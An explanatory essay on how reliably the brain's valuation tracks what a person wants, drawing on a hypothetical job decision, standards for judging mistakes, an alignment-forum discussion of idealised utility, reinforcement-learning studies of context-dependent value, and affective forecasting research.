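# Whether the brain's evaluation of what is desirable is a reliable judge of what a person wants

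## What it means for an evaluation to be wrong

To choose between options, a mind has to rate how desirable they are. Psychologists, economists, neuroscientists and AI researchers all study that rating, under names such as utility, value and valence. The part of a mind or machine that produces it is the evaluator. A human evaluator works quickly, from patchy memories and limited information, so its ratings are estimates and can be wrong. It is harder to say what they are wrong about. A guess at a suitcase's weight can be checked on a scale, but there are several possible measures of how much a person wants something, and they give different results.

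Suppose a drug company offers Dana, a hospital pharmacist, a job as a director with a much higher salary. The company is seventy minutes away by car, and she has five days to answer. She can't know how the next three years would go, so she relies on the salary, the title, a good feeling in the interview, and a friend's opinion of the firm. Together these make the offer seem better than staying, so she accepts, but eleven months later she regrets it.

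The salary was Dana's proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what a person cares about. She cares about security and her family, and pay loosely tracks both. Her endorsed values are those she would stand by after learning the facts, having the experience and reflecting on it, though theories of ideal preference differ over which of those conditions count. Her judgement of the job before she took it was a foresight evaluation, and her judgement eleven months on is a hindsight evaluation.

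Reward is any signal that an outcome was good or bad and from which a brain or program learns. Dana's job has given her many such signals, including a small thrill at her first payslip and, now, dread on Sunday evenings. Reward changes what she thinks of the job, but it is not the same thing as her values. One way to understand the relation is to treat reward as evidence about those values. The dread lowers her opinion of the job. If she then remembers that she dreaded Sundays through the first year of every job she ever had, the dread has another likely cause and she can discount it. She can also revise her opinion without any new feeling. If her doctor tells her that long drives are damaging her back, and she already cares about her back, she will immediately think less of the job.

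### Wrong about the outcome, or wrong about its worth

A simple model of an evaluator multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its value and adds up the results. The evaluation can be wrong because a probability or a value is wrong.

Dana expected to work about forty-five hours a week but works sixty. Her prediction was wrong, and better information would have corrected it. She drove the route before she accepted the job and correctly predicted a seventy-minute commute, but she gave it too little weight, an error that no amount of traffic data would have corrected.

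Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dana scored the offer against staying put, which counts as zero. She gave 30 points to the salary, 10 to the title, minus 10 to the expected hours and minus 10 to the drive. The total is 20, so she accepts. But the true hours deserve minus 25, and the drive, as she now feels about it, deserves minus 28. Correcting only the hours lowers the total to 5, and correcting only the drive lowers it to 2. Correcting both lowers it to minus 13. Since correcting either error alone would not have changed her decision, there is little point in asking which one caused the regret.

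It can also be unclear whether an error is one of prediction or valuation. Dana expected her new title to please her for years, but it pleased her for only two weeks. She made a bad prediction if her feelings count as part of the outcome, but if the outcome is only the title, which she received as promised, she overvalued it.

Decision theory has a formal version of this trouble. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, a person assigns probabilities to everything, including her own acts, and a theorem recovers her probabilities and utilities from her preferences, but not uniquely. Suppose Dana's new job can go well or badly. On one description, she thinks the chances are even if she accepts, and she rates a good result at 10, a bad one at minus 6 and staying at minus 2, so the job's expected utility is 2. On another, she thinks the chance of a good result is 68%, and the ratings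 are 6.7, minus 8.6 and minus 2.2, so the job's expected utility is about 1.8. If the probability that she stays also changes, from 50% to 45%, both descriptions rank every prospect built from these outcomes in the same order. An observer who knows only her preferences therefore can't tell whether she thinks the chances are even or is more optimistic and minds failure more. Separating a faulty prediction from a faulty valuation requires asking her what she expects as well as observing what she chooses.

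People can also regret a choice when they made neither kind of error. A choice with an 80% chance of going well goes badly one time in five, even if the person judged everything correctly. The person may also have changed since making the choice. Someone who says "I used to want to be a director" is describing a want they no longer have, while someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a director" is admitting they were mistaken about their own values. People often say both about the same episode.

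### Four standards for a mistake

The most familiar standard is later regret, which counts an evaluation as wrong if the person comes to wish she had chosen otherwise. Dana does wish this at month eleven. The standard has the advantage that she now knows things she could only guess at before, but regret also depends on how things turned out, which is partly luck.

Courts constantly face this problem. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove not only harm but also that the defendant breached a duty to behave reasonably. Parents who sue a school board under American disability law must show that the board's plan for their child was unreasonable. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that in such cases the bad result itself can indicate a bad decision. The same logic applies in private life. If careless job moves end in regret four times in ten and careful ones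 only one time in ten (again, invented figures), then learning that someone regretted a move multiplies the odds that it was careless by four. Even odds become four to one, which is decent evidence of carelessness but well short of proof.

The concern in the essay is hindsight bias. After an event happens, people tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did, and if it doesn't happen, they remember having thought it less likely. Dana may now be sure that she "always knew" about the hours. If so, she will blame her judgement for ignoring a warning she never had. Regret also depends on when she looks back. Suppose the company lets her work from home in her third year and she is glad she came. The evaluation she made in those five days hasn't changed, but judged by her regret, it was a mistake at month eleven and isn't one at month thirty.

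Another standard is informed reflection, or what Dana would conclude if she had the relevant facts and time to think. Rested and on holiday, she reconsiders the offer, including the sixty hours and the drive, and decides she would accept it again because the extra salary pays her brother's university fees. By this standard her evaluation was right, even though some of the reasoning behind it was poor and, on a Thursday night after a twelve-hour day, she would insist it was wrong. It is hard to know when she has reflected enough. Philosophers describe a state called reflective equilibrium, in which a person's decisions fit her considered values and more thought would change nothing, but few people could say whether they have reached it. Dana's reflection could also be mistaken, as her judgment of the drive was.

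We can test consistency by comparing one choice with another, without waiting for a later verdict. In the spring before the offer, Dana turned down a job with the same pay, title and promised hours at a company only forty minutes away, because she preferred the hospital. She then chose the seventy-minute job over the hospital. Yet she also prefers a short drive to a long one, other things equal. She can't consistently hold all three preferences unless something changed between the two choices. Her brother won his university place that summer, which may have changed what she wanted. If it did, an outsider who knew only the two choices would wrongly conclude that she had made an error. The test can also miss real errors, since someone who always takes the highest salary passes it even if they are miserable every time.

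The remaining standard is felt experience, or how good life is as it happens. If Dana recorded how she felt six times a day, her average would be lower than it was at the hospital, because she would so often be in the car or at her desk at nine in the evening. By this measure she chose badly, and her contentment in the third year doesn't erase the first year's ratings. But the ratings leave out whatever she cares about besides her own feelings, so her brother's degree hardly affects them.

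At month eleven, regret and felt experience count against the job, while reflection counts in its favour. The consistency standard shows a fault, but that fault may lie in the other choice or in neither. More data about Dana would not settle whether the evaluation was wrong, because someone would first have to decide which standard to judge an evaluation by.

### An internal score and an ideal one

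A 2022 exchange on an online forum described that problem concisely. The forum is about AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, but the participants argued largely from their own experience of making decisions. The first remark was that considering more plans, and more unusual ones, raises a person's chance of finding an excellent plan but also of hitting an adversarial input, an option that scores very highly because it exploits a flaw in the evaluator. A person could therefore be choosier about where to search, or could improve the evaluator and then search more widely more safely.

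One commenter asked what standard an evaluator could be improved against, and proposed an answer. Let Eval be the score a mind actually computes, and let U-ideal be the idealised utility function the mind ultimately cares about. Eval is a rough estimate of U-ideal, so another evaluator, Eval2, is better if it estimates U-ideal more closely. A mind that believes Eval2 is better will gladly switch to it. This also explains how a mind can use Eval to guard against Eval's own flaws. Suppose the mind uses Eval to assess the plan "search a huge range of plans and carry out whichever one Eval scores highest". Knowing that Eval is only an estimate, the mind can work out that some plans in that range have a very high Eval score but a very low U-ideal value, and that the search would tend to find them. It therefore gives the search plan a low score and doesn't carry it out. Whether real minds can protect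 themselves in this way is disputed.

A second participant found the model tempting but could not apply it to himself, because he had no specification of his ideal that he would consider safe to optimise for. The best-known candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He had first read about it on a blog, so it was unclear what he had been approximating before then. He would also drop the idea if he later concluded that it was a bad one, which would be odd if it defined his errors. He described his own evaluator as a mixture of gut feeling, explicit reasoning, philosophy and remembered answers. He believed that it had flaws because he had done things that he rated highly at the time and no longer endorsed. He had also watched propaganda lead other people to do plainly crazy things, and saw no reason why he couldn't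 talk himself into something just as bad. His modest remedies included looking for patterns in past mistakes, working on conflicts between his own judgements, and talking selectively to other people.

This is a strong reply to the claim that people consult an ideal, but a weaker one to the claim that an ideal exists. Sailors corrected their charts for centuries without a perfect chart, by comparing them with the coastline. The open question about U-ideal is whether there is anything similar against which to check a person's evaluations.

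A third commenter suggested replacing the ideal with two methods, one for estimating how good a plan will be and another for judging how good it was. A plan would be deceptive if it did well on the first and badly on the second. For example, an investor who underestimates the chance of losing a client's money gets a probability wrong. Someone who lets a friend persuade him that he will like coffee, and then dislikes it, knew exactly what would happen but was wrong about how he would judge it.

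The proposal is attractive because a person really does have both of the evaluations it compares. It treats misvaluation as a bad forecast of one's own later verdict, and somebody could in principle measure the gap. Its weakness is that it makes hindsight the final standard. The second participant had said that the people he saw doing crazy things "may or may not later regret" them. On the foresight-and-hindsight model, those who never regret them have made no error, since their two evaluations agree. A recruit who joins a cult expecting to find it wonderful, and who finds it wonderful because the cult has reshaped his judgement, has forecast his own verdict correctly. Most people would still want to say that something went wrong, but that requires a standard beyond the recruit's own hindsight, which is roughly what U-ideal was for. Someone in the same discussion asked whether anyone could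 name an occasion when they thought they had improved their evaluator and later regretted the improvement. If such cases exist, and anyone who has outgrown a youthful ideology may have one, then the later evaluator is not automatically the better one.

### A perfect judge and a good enough one

People can still tell a good job from a bad one. If the drug company had collapsed in Dana's second week and left her unpaid, she would have regretted the move, judged it a mistake on reflection, and been miserable from day to day. The standards conflict mostly when there are reasons both for and against a choice.

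The size of the errors also matters. Suppose some standard is the right one, and Dana's score for each option is within 10 points of the true value. Then the option she picks can be at most 20 points worse than the best one, which happens when she rates the best option 10 points too low and her pick 10 points too high. If she has three job offers with large differences between them, she will usually pick the best, and when she doesn't, she will lose little. Such an evaluator is good enough for ordinary choices, even if almost every score is slightly wrong.

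A perfect judge has to meet a much stricter requirement. Every option must have a correct value, so one of the rival standards, or some combination of them, must be right. The evaluator must then rank all options correctly, including those no one has thought of yet and those a skilled salesman has designed to mislead it. Dana's twenty years of sensible decisions about flats, friends and employers can't establish that. They are good evidence that her errors are small on those kinds of choices, but very little evidence about an option unlike any she has met, because the 10-point limit came from familiar cases and may not hold outside them.

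## How the brain computes value and where the computation distorts it

People can misjudge even familiar options. In several experiments, people learned what a set of options was worth in one setting, then chose badly when the same options appeared in another. This probably happens because of how the brain computes value from experience.

### Learning from prediction errors

For *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues asked 60 people to choose repeatedly between pairs of abstract symbols. One symbol paid €1 three times in four and nothing otherwise. Nobody told the participants the odds, so they had to learn them by trial and error.

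Psychologists and AI researchers model this kind of learning with a single number for each option. After each outcome, the learner works out the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, and adds a fraction of it to the old number:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose it is 0.2, close to the average of 0.24 that best fitted these participants' choices. A participant starts with a value of 0 for the symbol, and her first choice of it pays €1. The prediction error is 1, so the value rises to 0.20. Her second choice also pays €1, but she now expects 0.20, so the error is 0.80 and the value rises by 0.16 to 0.36. Her third choice pays nothing, so the error is minus 0.36 and the value falls by about 0.07, to 0.29.

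Over many more choices, the value climbs towards 75 cents, the symbol's true average. With a constant learning rate of 0.2, every win or blank still moves the value, so it keeps fluctuating around that average with a standard deviation of about 14 cents. A learning rate that shrank with experience would steady the value, but it would also make the learner slower to notice if the odds changed.

In AI, the critic is the part of a learning system that predicts future reward. In a long task such as chess, it can value a position by how often it leads to a win, well before the game ends. The symbol task is so short that the critic is just a list of learned values. Brain regions including the ventral striatum and the ventral prefrontal cortex carry signals like a critic's predictions, and dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that resembles the prediction error.

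The values then have to produce a choice. The usual model assumes that people tend to pick the higher value but sometimes don't:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^((value of B − value of A) / β))

Here β, the temperature, measures how random the choices are. The €1 symbol's partner paid €1 only one time in four, so the two were worth 75 and 25 cents on average. A learner with accurate values in euros and a β of 0.25 picks the better one 88% of the time. Another pair had the same odds but paid 10 cents, so its symbols were worth 7.5 and 2.5 cents. The same learner picks the better symbol in that pair only 55% of the time, because the 5-cent gap is small relative to β.

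Real people did much better than that with small stakes. Their accuracy on the 10-cent pairs was only about 10 percentage points lower than on the €1 pairs in one version of the experiment, and 5 points lower in the other. Something seems to have magnified the small stakes as they learned.

### Why a neuron rescales

Single neurons do something similar. The orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, is active when an animal compares goods. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, recorded neurons there while rhesus monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. In one session, a monkey treated a drop of its preferred juice as worth about 4.1 drops of the other. Some cells tracked how much of one particular juice was on offer, others tracked the value of the chosen juice, and others tracked which juice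 the monkey chose.

The cells that track an offer respond in nearly a straight line, so that each extra drop changes the firing by about the same amount. The steepness of the line depends on what else is available. If offers of a juice run from nothing up to a maximum of Q drops, the response of a fully adapted cell to q drops is roughly

firing above baseline = F × q / Q

where F is the cell's full range of firing. Doubling the maximum halves the response to any given amount. This is range adaptation, which means scoring an outcome relative to the range of outcomes in its context instead of on a fixed scale.

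A neuron has a maximum firing rate, and its firing varies from trial to trial even when the offer is the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell can add up to 40 spikes a second to its baseline and that its firing varies by about 4 spikes a second. On a fixed scale from 0 to 10 drops, each drop adds 4 spikes a second. If the offers never exceed 2 drops, the cell's responses to one drop and two drops differ by no more than the noise, and the monkey will often take the smaller amount by mistake. If the cell instead uses its whole range for 0 to 2 drops, the responses differ by 20 spikes a second.

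Rustichini and colleagues proved a general version of this. When cells' firing rates rise linearly with value, full range adaptation gives the animal the highest average value from its choices, provided that later stages take the rescaling into account. They also found that, for the offers in their experiments, a curved response would have earned the monkeys slightly more, but the cells stayed close to linear. The monkeys gained more from range adaptation than they lost from the linear response.

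The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call a strategy resource-rational if it gives the best results a mind can get within its limits on time and computation. Range adaptation is plausibly such a strategy. If it is, a brain with the same limits could not do better on average in the situations the strategy suits. It could still make large errors in particular cases, and it may do badly when the situation changes. The researcher also has to specify the goal that defines the "best" results. A code that earns a monkey the most juice is efficient at getting juice, and a human brain could be just as efficient at pursuing something the person doesn't endorse. The reasoning can also become circular, because a researcher who is free to choose the limits after seeing the behaviour can make almost any bias look efficient. The juice experiments are more convincing because they compared the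 cells with a calculated optimum and found a respect in which the cells fell short.

### Two formulas for relative value

Researchers disagree about how the brain rescales rewards, if it does. Under range normalisation, a reward's score is its position between the lowest and the highest reward in its context:

score = (reward − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Under divisive normalisation, the score is the reward's share of the total:

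score = reward / sum of all rewards in the context

Divisive normalisation comes from research on perception, where it is a good description of how sensory neurons respond to stimuli such as patches of light. The rules often give similar predictions, but an extra option affects them differently. The table shows how each would score a reward of 50 points.

| Rewards in the context | Range score of 50 | Divisive score of 50 |
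|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Under either formula, the same 50 points can get very different scores in different contexts. This does no harm while a person chooses only within one context, because both formulas keep the options there in the right order. But she can choose wrongly when she compares options from different contexts and remembers only their scores.

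### When 7.5 cents beats 25

Bavard and colleagues tested this in 2018 with four pairs of symbols. Two were the €1 and 10-cent pairs, and the other two involved losses of the same amounts. In those pairs, the best a participant could do was lose less often. Each symbol always appeared with the same partner. After 20 rounds with each pair, the participants took a surprise test that showed every possible pairing of the eight symbols four times. They had to pick the symbol with the higher value and got no feedback.

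The eight symbols included the better symbol of the 10-cent pair, worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol of the €1 pair, worth 25 cents on average. People chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time and the 25-cent symbol 41% of the time.

Each of these figures is the share of a symbol's appearances in which people picked it, averaged over all seven opponents. Someone who always chose the more valuable symbol would pick the 25-cent one in six of its seven pairings (0.86) and the 7.5-cent one in five of seven (0.71). People therefore picked the 7.5-cent symbol about as often as its value warranted, but picked the 25-cent symbol far less often than that. Rates like these could arise even if people chose correctly between the two symbols, but Bavard and colleagues checked the direct comparisons and found the reversal there as well.

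This is a mistake by most standards for judging an evaluation, because nobody in the experiment had a reason to prefer the symbol that paid a third as much. But no money depended on the test, although the experimenters asked people to answer as if it did.

The same reversal appears in other data when people choose directly between two options. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed a later experiment with 800 participants. One option gave a reward of 10 a quarter of the time, averaging 2.5, and another gave 1 three quarters of the time, averaging 0.75. People picked the better option in only 42% of choices between the two. Molinaro and Collins also reanalysed a study of 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Some symbols in that study won on only 10% or 20% of trials and otherwise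 gave nothing, while others never won but avoided a loss on 80% or 90% of trials. The symbols that sometimes won were worth more, but participants chose them only 40% of the time when the two kinds were paired.

To explain their results, Bavard and colleagues proposed that people learn from a mixture of absolute and relative reward:

learned reward = w × relative reward + (1 − w) × absolute reward

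The relative reward is 1 for the better outcome in a pair and 0 for the worse one, so losing nothing counts as 1 in a pair that involves losses. The weight w differed between people and averaged about 0.5.

With w at 0.5, the better symbol of the 10-cent pair has a relative value of 0.75 and an absolute value of 0.075, which average to about 0.41. The worse symbol of the €1 pair has a value of 0.25 on both scales, so its mixed value is also 0.25, and the 7.5-cent symbol ranks above it. The same error occurs whenever w is above about 0.26, so a person can keep a good deal of information about the actual amounts and still get this comparison wrong.

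Carelessness alone does not explain the error. People with a higher w tended to choose better in the 10-cent pairs during learning but worse in the final test. They also knew more about how the experiment worked, such as the fact that the symbols came in fixed pairs. The correlation between w and test performance is weaker evidence than it seems, because w is itself estimated from people's choices. But the shift from absolute to relative value was gradual. Absolute values predicted people's choices better in the first 40 trials, and relative values did so in the last 40. People who could also see what the other symbol would have paid relied more on relative value. The extra information about the pair seems to have helped them choose during learning but hurt their choices in the final test, which they did not know was coming.

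### Range, goals or habit

That mixture formula describes the choices well, but it doesn't establish that the brain rescales rewards. Other mechanisms could produce much the same reversal.

Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, first tested which of the two formulas fits better. Their experiments, with 500 participants in total, varied the spread of rewards and the number of options. Divisive normalisation implies that an 86-point option should seem much worse when people learn about it alongside options worth 14 and 50 points than alongside the 14-point option alone, because its score drops from 0.86 to 0.57. People chose it slightly more often after learning about it among three options. This time, participants knew that their choices in the final test would affect their pay.

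The result counts strongly against divisive normalisation in this kind of learning, though the rule might still apply to perception or to choices between items whose values are described to people. Range normalisation did better but also needed adjusting. It implies that the best option in every context should seem equally good, yet people still preferred a best option worth 86 to one worth 50. It also places a 50-point option halfway between options worth 14 and 86, but people treated it as hardly better than the 14-point one. To fit this last finding, Bavard and Palminteri raised the range score to a power that averaged about 3, which turns a score of 0.5 into roughly 0.13.

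Bavard and Palminteri next made the best option unavailable on some trials, so that people had to choose the middle one more often. People came to value the middle option more, both in later choices and in their ratings. Rescaling outcomes alone doesn't explain why choosing an option would make it seem better, so they changed their model to raise the rewards people obtained to a different power from the rewards they passed up. They suggested that people pay more attention to what they get than to what they miss.

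Molinaro and Collins offer a different explanation. On their account, people have the goal of picking the best available option, and reaching it is rewarding in itself:

learned reward = w × goal reward + (1 − w) × actual reward

The goal reward is 1 if the option turned out to be the best available and 0 otherwise. For the symbols in the 2018 experiment, this gives the same equation as the mixture of relative and absolute reward, so good fits to those data can't show which explanation is right. When Molinaro and Collins compared their model with a pure range model on the same data, the range model performed slightly better.

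A new experiment tested the theories against each other with two groups of three symbols, worth 14, 50 and 86 points in each group. On 20 trials, one group's 50-point symbol appeared with only the 14-point symbol, so it was the better option. On another 20 trials, the other group's 50-point symbol appeared with only the 86-point symbol, so it was the worse option. Range normalisation gives both 50-point symbols the same score if people treat each group of three as a single context. But when people had to choose between these two symbols, 76% of the time they picked the one that had been the better option. They also rated it at about 56 points on average, compared with 39 for the other.

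Molinaro and Collins had preregistered these predictions, and the effect appeared again in a second group of participants. People may have treated each pair as its own context, in which case range normalisation would predict the same preference. A control study that kept the unavailable symbols and their outcomes on the screen gave the same result, which makes this explanation less likely. However, anyone who learned to choose well also picked one middle symbol far more often than the other, so the preference could come from choosing that symbol repeatedly rather than from reaching a goal.

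In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) argue that the explanation is repetition. In their model, people learn rewards without rescaling them, but each choice also makes them more likely to choose the same option again. Every option has a repetition bias between 0 and 1. When a person chooses an option, its bias moves a fraction of the way towards 1, and when she chooses the option paired with it, its bias moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. Her choices depend on the sum of each option's learned value and its bias.

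This can reproduce the 2018 reversal. Suppose someone picks the 7.5-cent symbol on 70% of its learning trials and the 25-cent symbol on 20% of its trials. Each symbol's bias tends towards the share of its trials on which she chose it, so value plus bias is about 0.075 + 0.70 = 0.78 for the 7.5-cent symbol and 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 for the 25-cent symbol. She therefore favours the 7.5-cent symbol even though she has learned both values correctly.

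Wagner and colleagues tested the idea with nine new tasks and six published datasets. In some of the new tasks, two symbols each paid out about 70% of the time, but one was paired with a much worse alternative than the other. After equal practice with both pairs, 73% of people preferred the symbol with the much worse alternative, as theories of relative value also predict. In another task, the experimenters showed the pair with the smaller difference in payouts 50 times and the other pair only 30 times. Theories of relative value still predict a preference for the symbol with the worse alternative, but only 29% of people chose it. Most preferred the other symbol, which was equally good and which they had chosen more often during practice.

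This reversal is the best evidence for repetition, because the experimenters changed how often people met each pair. The model comparisons also support repetition. The repetition model fitted best in 12 of the 15 datasets and came second in the other three. In the 2018 data, it was the best model for 90% of participants.

An earlier study, by Bavard and colleagues in 2021, had found that a habit mechanism could not by itself account for large differences in reward. Wagner and colleagues reply that the model in that study let rewards reach about 7.5 but capped habit at 1, and that it strengthened the habit for the chosen option without weakening the habits for the others.

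The number of times a person chose an option doesn't fully explain its later appeal. In the experiments that sometimes blocked the best option, people chose the middle one on 48% of trials in one version and 67% in the other, but its later appeal was almost the same. The repetition model also fitted those data better when it ignored the trials on which the best option was blocked. It seems to matter whether a person chose an option freely or settled for it because a better one was unavailable. All these tasks were short and had stable odds. Wagner and colleagues accept that repetition may operate alongside rescaling or goals.

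If the brain rescales rewards as it learns, or adds a bonus for reaching a goal, the stored value is itself distorted. If the error comes from repetition instead, the stored value may be accurate, with the distortion entering only at the moment of choice. But when two symbols were equally good, participants tended to rate the one they had chosen more often higher, with a correlation of 0.43. Either repeated choice influences what people believe an option is worth, or participants chose some symbols more often because they already overrated them.

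### Monkeys that allow for the range

The juice experiments give a reason to be cautious about inferring that choices are distorted because neurons rescale. Suppose a monkey treats one drop of juice A as worth 2.5 drops of juice B, and the experimenter then doubles the largest amount of B on offer. The neurons that track B adapt, so each drop of B now produces half as much firing. If the monkey simply compared the firing for the two juices, it would now want 5 drops of B for one of A, and an experimenter could give it almost any preference by changing the range of amounts on offer.

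Rustichini and colleagues tried this in 220 sessions, doubling or halving the range of one juice partway through each. If nothing corrected for the adaptation, the exchange rate between the juices should have differed by a factor of 2 between the two halves of a session. The average ratio was 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from no change, so some later stage of the decision circuit must compensate. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that the connections from the adapted neurons change strength in proportion to the range, so that a drop of juice has the same influence on the choice whatever the maximum. Adaptation would then let the monkeys discriminate more finely without distorting their preferences.

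Human participants may not have been able to make the same correction. The monkeys knew the juices and saw the amounts on offer in each trial, whereas the people had to remember the value of an arbitrary symbol they had learned about in an earlier context. If they had stored "usually the good one" and forgotten whether the stakes were €1 or 10 cents, they could not have recovered the amount later. This is a conjecture, but it fits one of the model comparisons in the 2018 study. Bavard and colleagues found that a model that stores absolute values and rescales them only at the moment of choice could not produce the reversals.

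If Wagner and colleagues are right, the monkey and human results don't conflict, because the human errors come mainly from repetition rather than rescaled rewards. The two explanations imply different remedies for someone comparing options she learned about separately. If she remembers only relative scores, she needs to look up the actual amounts again. If habit is the problem, she may already know the amounts, and needs to notice that she is leaning towards an option because she has often picked it before.

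## Errors in predicting and remembering how good things are

The symbols in those experiments paid cash, so an experimenter could say exactly what each one was worth. Few everyday choices can be valued so exactly. People choose a holiday, a dentist or a job partly for how it will feel, which they have to predict. They can also rely on memory if they have tried the option before. Dana had never been a director, so her good opinion of the job was mostly a forecast. If a recruiter calls her next year about another director's job, her opinion of that one will be mostly memory.

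An outcome's decision utility is the weight it gets in a choice, and its experienced utility is how good it feels while it happens. To check a forecast or a memory, a researcher has to measure experienced utility, usually by asking people to rate how they feel at the time. The researcher can score a whole episode by multiplying each rating by how long the feeling lasted and adding the products. This assumes that two minutes of pain rated 4 are as bad as one minute rated 8, and people may not use the scale that way. The assumption isn't needed to compare two episodes if one contains all the pain of the other and then some more, because that episode has more total pain however people use the scale.

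### Breakups, tenure and a lost election

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) collected such forecasts from 571 students at the University of Texas. Students who had never been through a breakup rated their current happiness at 5.27 out of 7 and predicted that it would be 3.89 two months after one. But students who had broken up with someone in the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42. Forecasts about being in a relationship were much more accurate. Single students predicted that their happiness would be 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who had been in one for up to six months rated theirs at 5.91.

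The forecasts and the experiences came from different people, which weakens the comparison. Some of the students who had been through a breakup had presumably ended the relationship themselves, and the students who had never been through one may have been those whom a breakup would upset most.

Assistant professors work for years towards tenure, a permanent post. Gilbert and colleagues asked 33 of them how happy they would be if they received it and if they were refused, and compared these predictions with the happiness reported by 47 people who had received tenure and 20 who had been refused.

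| Average happiness (1 to 7) | Granted: forecast | Granted: reported | Refused: forecast | Refused: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, and the reported difference was about 0.5. But only seven people in the sample had missed tenure that recently, so the true difference could easily be a point or more. The forecasts for years 6 to 10 were close to the reports. The professors knew they would recover from a refusal but expected recovery to take longer than it seems to.

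For a third study, the researchers questioned the same people before and after the event. They stopped 57 voters outside a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day and predicted 4.07 if she lost. After the loss, they reported 5.33. The sample is tiny, and the paper gives the number of these supporters as 10 in its text and 15 in its table. But because the same people made the forecasts and the later reports, the gap can't be due to one group being calmer than another. Their rating of the winner, George W. Bush, as a future governor also rose slightly, from 2.93 to 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his record as governor can't explain the change.

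Across the three studies, the tendency to overestimate the effect of bad events had an average size of about 0.4, measured as a correlation. For good events it was between 0.02 and 0.12. An error that affects only losses can make people too cautious. Suppose a single student bases her expectations on the breakup study's averages and thinks a new relationship is equally likely to last or to end. She expects to gain 0.62 points of happiness if it lasts and to lose 1.38 if it ends. On average she expects to lose 0.38, so she stays single. If her happiness would be no lower two months after a breakup, she should have expected to gain 0.31.

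### Why forecasts overshoot

When people imagine an event, they tend to think about little else. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) use the term focalism for people's tendency to overestimate how much they will think about an event later and underestimate how much other things will affect them. Football fans imagining a win, for example, forget that they will also have deadlines at work. In an earlier experiment, students predicted how they would feel after a match more accurately, though still with some error, if they first wrote a detailed diary of what else they would be doing that week.

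Focalism should exaggerate good and bad events alike, so it doesn't explain why the error was so much larger for bad ones. Gilbert and colleagues propose that people also fail to foresee how they will adapt to bad news. A rejected lover decides the relationship was never right, and a professor refused tenure decides the committee was biased. The researchers compare these habits to an immune system, and call the failure to anticipate them immune neglect. To test the idea, they told students their personality was the least attractive of three types. The verdict came from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians, whose judgment is harder to dismiss. Students who only predicted their reactions expected to feel equally bad in either case.

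Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible cause of that asymmetry. Losing an election may feel worse at first than winning one feels good, which would give people more reason to expect a loss to affect them for longer.

A forecast can also go wrong because of how the person feels while making it. Projection bias is the tendency to value a future outcome partly as if one's present state would continue. Economists model it as a mixture:

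forecast value = (1 − k) × value in the future state + k × value in the present state

Here k is 0 for someone who allows fully for the change and 1 for someone who ignores it. Suppose a hungry woman is shopping for a snack to eat after a large lunch tomorrow. Cake is worth 8 points to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and an apple is worth 4 either way. She will be full by then, so she should buy the apple. But she values the cake at 2 + 6k, so she buys the cake if k is more than a third. Moods can have the same effect. For example, someone who is miserable on Monday may turn down an invitation to a party on Saturday.

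Unlike focalism, projection bias can make forecasts either too high or too low. Hungry shoppers overvalue tomorrow's food, while full shoppers undervalue it. The average of their forecasts might be accurate even though almost every shopper made an error.

### Feeling bad about it, or feeling bad

The usual forecasting study asks a question that people may misread. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they ask the same people, or others who have been through the event, how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, argued that many forecasters take the question to be about their feelings towards the event. If so, the forecast and the later report measure different things, and they will differ even if the forecaster knows herself perfectly. This misreading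 differs from focalism, in which a person understands the question but predicts wrongly.

The two feelings can be very different. In research that Levine and colleagues describe, people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their daily moods were no worse than before. Yet when researchers asked about the attacks themselves, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. If an event affects people only while they think about it, then

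effect on average mood = share of time spent thinking about it × strength of feeling at those times

If a voter feels 3 points worse whenever she thinks about a lost election, and she thinks about it for 5% of the day, she is only 0.15 points less happy on average.

Levine and colleagues tested their argument on 394 students who had a favourite in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, the students predicted how happy they would be just after a win by Barack Obama. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 out of 9, whether asked about their happiness in general or about the result. After the election, those asked about their happiness in general were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted. Those asked about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted, with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations.

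Forecasts and later feelings about the election result also had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.30 for happiness in general. The first figure overstates how well people forecast their feelings, because it pools Obama's and McCain's supporters. It was easy to predict that Obama's supporters would be pleased and McCain's would not, and that difference alone produces a high correlation.

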